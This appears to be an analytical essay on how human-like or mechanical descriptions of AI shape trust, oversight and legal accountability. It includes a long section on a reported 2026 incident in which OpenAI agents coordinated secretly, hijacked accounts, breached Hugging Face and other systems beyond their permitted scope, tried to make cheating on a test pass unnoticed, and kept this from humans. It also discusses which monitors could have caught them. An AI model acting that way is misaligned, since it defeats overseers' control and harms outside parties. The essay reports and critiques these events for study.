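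The videos made by Chen and colleagues fit Macrine's view less well, since a few minutes of description changed how much mind people attributed to language models. Macrine could reply that those participants were stating beliefs, and that their reactions during a conversation might not have changed. Researchers could test this by showing people either the machine video or the companion video, then having them talk to either a neutral or a warm chatbot. If Macrine is right, the chatbot's style should affect their reactions much more than the video does. Even then, people who react to a chatbot as if it were human may not trust it more, as the trust game showed.

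### Trust and the quality of oversight

Experiments have found fairly consistently that human-like wording and design have little effect on average trust, and that the direction of the effect varies by product and country. Much less is known about oversight, which can't be inferred from trust because a person can trust a machine less without overseeing it better.

Suppose a system makes 100 loan recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. An officer who accepts them all gets 90 decisions right. A second officer is suspicious of machines and reverses 10 recommendations at random. On average she corrects one error and spoils nine good decisions, which leaves 82 right. A third officer reverses eight of the wrong recommendations and two of the right ones, and gets 96 right. The second and third officers accept the same number of recommendations, so a measure of how much they rely on the system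 could not distinguish them, and a questionnaire about trust might not either.

Researchers measuring oversight need to count both the errors people catch and the good decisions they overturn. Inie and colleagues asked only about preferences, and the trust game had no right answers. Chen and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues included wrong answers, but their tasks were short and half of the answers were wrong. In most jobs, errors are far rarer and attention fades over months. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, so even an attentive overseer may not add much.

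These experiments also cover only part of human control. Participants could reject an answer, but they could not change the system's purpose, examine how it worked or stop it from being used on other people. Laws that require human oversight usually assume that someone can do at least some of this. Researchers could test whether the description matters for such a person by giving two groups of working loan officers the same system, described to one group in mechanical terms and to the other in human-like terms. They could plant errors at a realistic rate and compare over several months which mistakes each group caught and which of those led someone to question the rule.

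## Who answers for a delegated decision, and does the description of the machine change that?

An overseer who misses a machine's error may have to answer for it, even if she had little chance of catching it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into responsibility for an action, the duty to explain it to someone entitled to ask, and exposure to a sanction, which may only be blame. When one person decides alone, all three normally fall on that person. Delegation can separate them, so that one person gets the blame while another knows the reasons but has no duty to explain them.

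### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. For ordinary products, a shared understanding of normal use divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If someone burns his house down while using a candle normally, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

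A machine that keeps learning after it is sold has no fixed range of normal behaviour. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to be held responsible for them. Unless society stops using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, it faces a "responsibility gap".

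This argument concludes too quickly that nobody is responsible for an unpredictable error. A manufacturer that sells a lift that learns by trial and error knows that the lift will make errors, though not which ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot predict the result, but she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue, although it may be the more useful one for the executive who missed his meeting.

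*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares AI with artificial agents of legend such as the Golem, places responsibility entirely with people and institutions. That doesn't settle which person to hold responsible. The responsibility gap is narrower for systems that stop learning before anyone uses them, as many credit-scoring systems do, because their developers can at least test the same version that customers will get.

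### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, shows that somebody is often blamed anyway, and that it may be the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a system she barely controlled.

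One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that this focus on them hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

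In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the driver, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She bore some responsibility, so she was not simply a crumple zone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly.

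### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" because they wanted to rule out supervision in name only, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The term still has no generally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, intended as requirements for designers.

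The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. To test this, we ask what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. A weapon that would fire anyway fails the condition, even if no children happen to be there. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them also fails, however often it is right.

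The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human who designed or used the system. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty. He also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility for a crash may trace to one of them.

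Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, so both can apply to systems too fast for anyone to supervise step by step. But the person in control may then be a designer or legislator, and the user may have none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and they leave open whose reasons it should track. A credit score, for example, might track a lender's reasons very well and ignore everything an applicant considers relevant. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law, so a court could not simply apply it.

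### Who answers for a rejected job application?

Loi and Spielkamp describe a human resources employee in the public sector who uses software that rates applicants' CVs. She has had too little training to know that the software is unsuitable for some posts. Her managers strongly encourage her to use it for all of them, and she has little time to assess applicants herself. Suppose the software gives a good applicant a low rating, she rejects him, and he asks why. She can honestly say that she relied on the rating because she believed it was fair and accurate, which explains her behaviour but does not justify the rejection.

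There is not much of a responsibility gap here, because managers decided where to use the software and how much training to provide. This is true even if the software kept learning from each round of hiring and its supplier could say, like the lift manufacturer, that nobody could have predicted this rating. A crumple zone is more likely, because the employee's name is on the rejection letter and so the complaint reaches her first. Loi and Spielkamp point out that the applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the employee's department but not from her boss.

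Suppose the post involves working with children and the software ignores fostering experience. The tracking condition fails because an applicant who has fostered for ten years gets the same rating as one who never has, although the employee would consider the difference important if she read both CVs. The tracing condition also fails if nobody both understood the software's limits and took responsibility for using it on this post. The employee used it without understanding it, and the supplier's engineers may have understood it but known nothing about the post.

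The employer could correct much of this without changing the software. A named manager could learn the software's limits and decide which posts it suits. The employer could also give the employee enough time to read CVs and the authority to overrule the ratings. Loi and Spielkamp stress that such problems also arise with models that are not opaque. Even a simple points table can mislead an employee who does not know what it leaves out.

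### Should people delegate the decision at all?

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Opaque Machines*, replies that people cannot delegate moral accountability to a machine, so they should choose which decisions to delegate before asking how to control the machine. He is particularly concerned about opaque machines that make value judgements, because nobody can check whether the considerations behind the judgement were acceptable. In 2020, for example, a US embassy official told the architect Eyal Weizman that an algorithm had identified a security threat related to him, but said he did not know what had triggered it. A human was involved, but he had no information that would let him challenge the algorithm's result.

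Predictions are sometimes hard to separate from value judgements. The loan example is an easy case, since a lender can delegate the estimate of default and keep the choice of how much risk to accept. A rating of job applicants is harder to divide, because people disagree about what makes a good candidate. If the software was trained on past hiring decisions, its ratings already reflect the views of the people who made them.

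Susienka goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that in at least some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision, even if a machine would reach the same conclusion as human experts. Someone sentenced to life in prison or denied cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for that person's life. She also thinks people who hand over such decisions to machines damage their own dignity, because they stop taking responsibility for one another.

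Greater accuracy does not answer this objection or Weizenbaum's. But human decisions can be careless too, and a judge who copies a risk score without thinking has not given the defendant what Susienka wants. A defendant might also prefer a good model that would free him to a judge who appreciates his situation and jails him anyway. Susienka leaves it to public debate to set the limits of the right, which seems sensible because people may disagree about what they would give up for a human decision.

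### Could the machine answer for itself?

If AI systems were enough like people, we might hold the systems responsible. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that this idea depends on confusing two views of agency. On the "mechanistic" view, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts when its surroundings do not match those goals. A simple robot can meet this definition, and Dai allows that a language model might too. The tests for agency proposed by Orseau and Kenton and their colleagues are also mostly about agents of this kind.

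On the "volitional" view, which Dai takes mainly from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent has purposes of its own and cares about what kind of person it becomes. For example, someone may refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be brave. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that purpose. If somebody ran the same program to calculate digits of pi, it would be calculating pi. Dai thinks AI systems have only the purposes that people give them, though she admits that nobody can prove this by experiment.

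Dai also argues that mechanistic agency is not enough for moral responsibility. A responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. A language model does not take an action just by writing that it is the better one. This argument has weakened since 2024, because models now often have tools that let them act. Her objection about penalties still stands. Holding an agent responsible implies a penalty meant to change its future behaviour, and it is unclear what would count as one for a model. Developers can retrain a model, but engineers can also adjust a lift without punishing it.

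Dai would rather examine the people who make a system, how they settle their disagreements about values, and what standards apply to the system's job. We hold a doctor accountable for malpractice by professional standards, without first deciding whether she is a good person. Even if a machine had a human-like mind, that would not excuse the company that used it, since employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work.

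### When a chatbot apologised for a company

Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes how several news outlets treated a chatbot's text as its maker's answer in January 2026. People had been using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing its safeguards, but xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and it generated text saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. The error appears to have spread from a Reuters story, which Reuters later amended. When Reuters asked xAI's press office for comment, it received only the stock reply "legacy media lies".

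The apology read like a company taking responsibility, but Grok could not investigate how the images had been made, and no one at xAI had promised a review. Ball quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who called this kind of reporting a gift to technology companies that would rather not answer for their products.

The same mistake can count against a company. Publishers suing Google over copyright cited a response from its Gemini model stating that it had been trained on a particular novel. A human author's admission to having read a book would be useful evidence. But a model generally cannot access its training data after training, so Ball argues that Gemini could not determine whether the novel was there. To find out what a company did, someone has to question its staff or examine its records.

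### "The AI decided" and "it is only a tool"

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) tested whether the description of an AI system changes whom people hold responsible. They took their subject from a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more human-like assigned it more responsibility. When the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, participants assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who developed it.

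Human-like language therefore moved responsibility from the user towards the developer, and describing the system as a tool moved it back. The study was about art, so people might judge a lost job or a refused loan differently. But it suggests that a company that buys a system would benefit from saying that the AI decided, because this directs attention to the machine and whoever built it. The company that sold the system would benefit from calling it only a tool, because people usually blame the user of a tool. A company in xAI's position could use either excuse, by letting the chatbot apologise or by blaming the people who typed the prompts.

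Air Canada tried a version of the first excuse after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation, because the chatbot was part of its website. The ruling did not depend on how the chatbot worked or whether it understood anything.

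### What the law assumes

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Both definitions describe a machine-based system, with some varying degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Neither mentions thoughts, intentions or resemblance to people. This is close to the definition of a decision engine, though it also covers chatbots. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a points table written entirely by hand could fall outside the definition, although discrimination law would still apply to it.

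Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's outputs and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists software that rates job applicants as high-risk, so the employee in Loi and Spielkamp's example would be entitled to better training than she got.

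These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect that July, as The National Law Review reported the same month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

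EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the applicant could otherwise be left without protection, because the agency would not have to explain a decision attributed to the lender, and the lender usually could not explain how the score was calculated.

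The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid these rules by putting a person at the end of the process. A probability of default is a prediction, but the law may treat it as a decision when the people who receive it nearly always follow it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier of hiring software if employers routinely reject everyone the software gives a low rating. Courts will still have to decide how much a person must depart from the scores before the decision counts as that person's own.

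California has dealt more directly with the defence that "the AI decided". Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This does not make the defendant automatically liable. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the delay. Defendants can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, so a company sued over its hiring software can still blame the employee who relied on it.

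## Does avoiding human terms make AI behaviour harder to foresee?

Some people think that avoiding human terms makes AI accidents harder to foresee. Someone who thinks of an AI system as a calculation may not expect it to recruit helpers or hide what it has done. This objection drew wide attention in August 2026, after two reports on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

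Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated how some 1,200 agents built a secret message board and coordinated through it in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

### The argument over AI "civilizations"

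The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold both reports in an essay called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three secret civilisations of agents, each building on what the last had left. He compared two coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and he called agents that ended their own runs to help the rest "brave comrades". After readers complained, he wrote in an addendum that the behaviour made no sense without words like intention and collaboration, and that he would also call an alien species a civilisation if it behaved this way.

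In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that thinking of agents in human terms helps predict their behaviour. Agents worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some gave up their own runs for the group. Goedecke thinks people who see agents as broadly human-like would expect all of this, whereas those who see them as ordinary programs need a new theory for each behaviour.

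In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson replied that neither report mentions civilisations, and that Patel's story distracts from what people at OpenAI did wrong. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* collects similar objections. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that such language could draw attention away from lax containment and testing, and lead people to think AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini blamed the race between AI companies, which makes security a cost.

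In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio objects to the number of agents as well as the language, pointing out that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. He attributes the attack more to OpenAI's decisions than to any rebellion. The company switched off the model's safety mechanisms, gave it impossible tasks, and left it an indirect route to the internet.

### Predicting behaviour without claiming feelings

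Olson is right that an agent can write "emotional check" in its reasoning without having an emotion, but Goedecke's argument doesn't depend on the agent having one. He points out that we can say Hamlet wants justice, or that Amazon is afraid of a competitor, without thinking that either feels anything. This is Dennett's intentional stance again. Goedecke also argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, which may be true but doesn't strengthen his case about prediction.

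Patel is less careful, writing that the agents became "giddy with excitement" and that working on impossible tasks probably felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall. The agents' success at coordinating does not support these claims about experience. The impression that the agents had feelings comes partly from how their messages look. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explains that models work by multiplying numbers but communicate in English, so the message board looked eerily like people talking.

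Venkatesh Rao offers a position between Patel's and Olson's. His example is Cutie, an Isaac Asimov robot that runs a power station well because it falsely believes it is serving a "Master". Similarly, an AI agent's excited message may spur other agents to act even if the agent felt no excitement when writing it. An overseer should then read such messages as possible causes of what happens next, but not as reliable reports of the agent's internal state.

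### Who predicted the behaviour?

Goedecke claims that people who see AI as human-like have made better predictions. He says they arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025.

Both examples are weaker than they sound. For the 2009 example, he links to a post on the forum LessWrong, "Bayesians vs. Barbarians", which imagines ideally rational people defending their country and accepting sacrifices because they reason well about what their side needs. The post gives us no particular reason to expect the same from a network trained on ordinary human writing.

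For 2025, Goedecke links to a podcast episode with the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell. But in February of that year, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. They did not forecast a secret message board, but their warning depends on how much control people give up, so it would also hold for agents that were nothing like people. Goedecke concedes that his comparison is "partly unfair", because a system's capabilities are plausibly separate from how human-like it is.

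Security specialists had also predicted this kind of attack. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that before Hugging Face knew who was behind the attack, it announced that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario its industry had been predicting. An attacker has a target and looks for a way in, and a company can prepare for that without deciding whether the attacker has a mind.

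Thinking of agents as people also led Patel to a wrong forecast. Before he had seen the reports, he interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, and doubted that agents could keep a conspiracy secret, because he thought some of them would surely tell. The investigators found that many agents noticed that the group's conduct was unethical, but none tried to alert a human.

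Salvaggio's point about copies helps explain the silence. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a conspiracy, the probability that nobody would report it would be 0.99^1200, or about 6 in a million. But runs of one model are far from independent. If training has produced a model that doesn't report other agents, adding more copies hardly raises the chance of a report.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, drew almost the opposite lesson from Goedecke's about the same cooperation in *Import AI 471*. He thinks people have historically been very bad at coordinating in this way, and he worries that AI systems are both better at it and much faster. If he is right, an overseer who pictured 1,200 people would have expected too little coordination.

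The larger problem with Goedecke's argument is that human-likeness fits too many outcomes. He uses it to explain agents that sacrificed themselves as well as agents that argued or refused to cooperate. People do all of these things, so a forecast must also specify which behaviour is likely under which conditions. Goedecke published his explanation after the results were known.

### Did the agents learn this from human writing, or from their training?

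In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain the attack as role play learned from human writing, much as the persona account explains a chatbot's behaviour. An agent also uses software tools to act out its story. OpenAI had asked these agents to play hackers, and they could prompt one another into other roles through the message board. For example, one agent had apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in. It then read a message saying "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treated this as authorisation and rejoined the attack.

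Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns of text without understanding them. Goedecke replies that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human text to act like a human has accepted his view without noticing. His reply is reasonable, since both sides would expect teamwork from such a system. They differ more over how stable its behaviour will be. A person who has stopped for moral reasons may give in to pressure, but we would expect some sign of the earlier objection. If an agent is continuing a story, the objection may disappear entirely, because a single message can change the plot.

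OpenAI's training provides another explanation. Patel reports that the company was training the model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. Agents that found ways to exchange messages or reach the internet probably scored higher during this training, which would have reinforced both habits. The hierarchy is also less surprising than it looks, because developers commonly build a "swarm" by having one program split a job into steps and send each step to another program (Newport, 2026, *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*).

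Salvaggio gives two figures that support an explanation from training and circumstances. About 95% of the agents involved came from an internal OpenAI model, although the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time. Both models learned from human text, so resemblance to people does not by itself explain why one of them dominated. (OpenAI may also have started many more runs of the internal model, which would weaken this evidence.)

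The second figure concerns tasks that no model had ever solved. They made up 22% of the test (198 of 898 tasks) but 93% of the tasks that the agents ended up discussing. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks set off the behaviour. Someone who knows that frustrated people cheat could have predicted this, but so could an engineer who knew about the boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race.

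Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model with and without the training in collaboration. Supporters of each view would have to record beforehand how many agents they expected to cooperate and how many they expected to report the others. If hierarchy and self-sacrifice appeared just as often without the training, Goedecke's case would be much stronger.

### What would an overseer have done differently?

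OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the agents before the July attack. According to Patel, agents had been leaving messages in a shared service for downloading software since May, and by 4 July they had sent so many that the service crashed. Staff noticed the crash and repaired a security hole that the agents had used. The repair also happened to delete the messages, but staff did not realise that agents had been communicating. Within days, another group of agents had set up a new message board.

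This episode supports the objection from prediction, because people treated a sign of coordination as a software fault. But Patel's account doesn't show that they missed the coordination because they avoided human terms. Someone who treated the sign as an intrusion, in the security specialist's sense, would also have asked what the messages were for.

An overseer who took each description seriously would have had different worries.

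| How she thinks of the agents | What she would expect | What she would probably do | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group of people | Teamwork, secrecy and some dissent | Watch how agents communicate, and rely partly on some reporting others | All the copies of one model may stay silent |
| Characters in a story | Sudden changes of role | Limit what agents can read from one another | Training may have built in habits that persist in any role |
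| Programs seeking a high score | Cheating wherever a task is impossible | Remove impossible tasks, let agents give up, close shared services | Some agents may lower their own score to help others |

The last of these gaps is real. Many agents that ended their own runs believed a check for cheating would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. But Patel quotes the reasoning of one that thought it still had something to lose and ended its run anyway, because the information would be valuable to many others. A program that pursued only its own score would not have done this, though a person might have. Still, "sacrifice" exaggerates what the agent gave up, since ending one run leaves every other copy of the model as it was.

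Correctly identifying the agents' goal matters more than choosing a vocabulary. The technology newsletter Platformer admitted that until the investigation it had been wrong about why they attacked. Many people assumed that they wanted the test answers. In Patel's account, they could already get the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that their cheating would pass as honest work. An overseer who guarded only the answers would have left the scoring method unprotected.

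OpenAI could also have caught the attack with a tool it already knew how to build. According to its report, quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence that agents used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face from 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who found the evidence, thinks catching this activity could have prevented the July attack.

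The company could have switched on its monitor regardless of what its staff called the agents. But such a monitor is useful only if what agents write helps predict what they will do. One agent wrote that an attack on outside systems was beyond its permitted scope, that its peers were doing it, and that "We should continue." An overseer who dismissed this as meaningless text would have ignored a clear warning. On this point the incident supports Goedecke's view, though an overseer could act on the warning without believing that the agent felt any loyalty to its peers.

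### Does calling an agent a program make people complacent?

Patel's supporters also worry that people who hear that an agent is only a program will underestimate it. Newport's article gives this some support, because it shows how a mechanical description of a familiar product can make an unusual event seem smaller than it was. He explained agent swarms as a way of managing prompts, which is a fair description of ordinary coding products. On 1 September he added a correction, because his explanation gave the impression that OpenAI had launched only a small number of independent programs. According to Patel, it had launched tens of thousands of agents.

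The critics of human terms still take the attack seriously. Olson calls the danger real, and Salvaggio thinks a company that optimises a model to find security holes must prepare for it to find them. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan give a similar warning without attributing human motives to AI. In one of their examples, an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

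In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) deny that the attack was a case of rogue AI. They call language models "plot extenders", which carry a plan forward from within and cannot step back to judge whether it still makes sense. "Cannot" seems too strong, since a few of OpenAI's agents did hold back for ethical reasons. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right, their view is hardly reassuring, because people need to watch a system closely if it cannot recognise an absurd plan. Both accept that such systems pose risks.

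Patel's main fear does not depend on his vocabulary either. He asks whether smarter models with similar incentives to cheat could manipulate the training of their successors. Like other ways of losing control of AI, this would not require a human motive. In his addendum, he says readers can call the agents programs if they like, but points out that these programs gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

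The critics think complacency about companies is the greater danger. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that saying a model "went rogue" shifts the blame to the model. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing by writing as if the models were the main actors. Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, everyone would still have blamed OpenAI. That is a good answer about liability, but it is less convincing about attention, because a reader can accept that OpenAI was responsible and still think mostly about the interns.

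Patel's essay does describe the impossible tasks, the weak check for cheating and the staff who missed the message board. A survey could test whether his readers remember these failures as well as they remember Alexander the Great, but neither side cites one.

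## Is the non-human account consistent and fair to the evidence?

Patel and his critics argued mainly about how wording affects readers. A description of AI could make people more careful and still be wrong, unfair or inconsistent. Most objections on those grounds concern language models, because few people think a credit score has a mind.

### "It is only statistics"

Sceptics often say that a language model is only a program that predicts the next word. Their opponents answer with an argument about levels of description:

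1. A brain consists of neurons that pass signals to one another, but this does not show that its owner has no beliefs.
2. A language model consists of calculations that predict text, which is the same kind of fact about a different system.
3. Therefore, this fact alone does not show that a language model has no beliefs.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a language model is more than a word predictor, because developers also train it to answer questions and give advice. They use the same reasoning to explain why a sceptic would be right to call the model a word predictor rather than just a "number cruncher". The computer is multiplying numbers, but developers adjusted those numbers to make the model predict words well. They compare the further training to the history of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers added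 colours and moulds for children and it became a toy. Being used as a toy would not have been enough to make it one. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have changed it little since, so on this view it is still a water displacer.

Saying that a model predicts the next word also explains too little. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict the next word, so that fact cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

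Linguists have a version of the same dispute. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject the inference that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings. Children learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. In a 2018 experiment they cite, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a shallow rule based on word order. Such a rule moves the first auxiliary verb, turning "The dog that can swim is asleep" into "Can the dog that swim is asleep?" In 2025, other researchers trained models on the same examples with a different objective, and the models learned to use sentence structure.

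The argument from levels succeeds against the word "only". It removes a bad reason for denying that a model has beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that the model has any, since a pocket calculator also has several levels of description. Each level needs its own evidence. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes this point with a thermostat: the physics of its metal strip explains how it responds to temperature, but not whether the response is regular, which somebody has to measure. (*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) is itself a study of patterns in model-generated text.)

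A statistical explanation of what an AI does sometimes counts against a mental one. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) says that this requires the two explanations to compete and the statistical one to be better. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself arithmetic, so "it predicts text" does not compete with "it can add". But when a chatbot says it is in pain, the countless human reports of pain in its training text plausibly explain the statement completely, and supposing that the chatbot feels pain adds nothing to the explanation. The argument that AI is "only statistics" is therefore much stronger against claims that it has feelings than against claims that it has abilities.

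Emily Bender, a linguist who helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", objects to comparing brains with computers at all. Her talk *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2025) lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways that AI research and sales dehumanise people. Her objection is a reason to be careful about how we describe people, but it does not fix the flaw in the sceptic's inference about machines.

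Little about safety depends on whether language models are just next-token predictors. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber write that if they were, it would be hard to see why they might threaten human existence, but this does not follow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by producing tokens that software tools carried out as commands, and they would have done the same damage whether or not they were just predicting tokens.

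### A double standard for machines

A student who knows her subject can fail an exam because she is nervous, and we do not conclude from this that she knows nothing. Yet researchers often conclude that a language model lacks an ability because it failed a test. They are not entitled to that conclusion unless they have evidence that justifies treating the model differently from the student.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an unequal comparison between people and language models. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether each could match verbs to their subjects in nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the girl near the cats feeds are hungry". People did better on the difficult sentences, which looked like a limit on what the models could learn about grammar. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback,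 while the models had received none. In 2023, Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples at the start of the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

A model may fail at a task because of something people hardly notice. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception rather than on thought.

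How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable system would fail the same test. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that a model has some ability, and that a model without it would fail 90% of the time. If the test is so awkward that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, one failure lowers her estimate only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40

If a capable model would fail just 10% of the time, the same failure lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10.

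Sceptics may also dismiss a success because the machine achieved it in an unfamiliar way, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A machine that had only memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not do any sum outside the table, but one with a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. Claude's odd method for adding 36 and 59 would count against its ability only if it failed on other sums.

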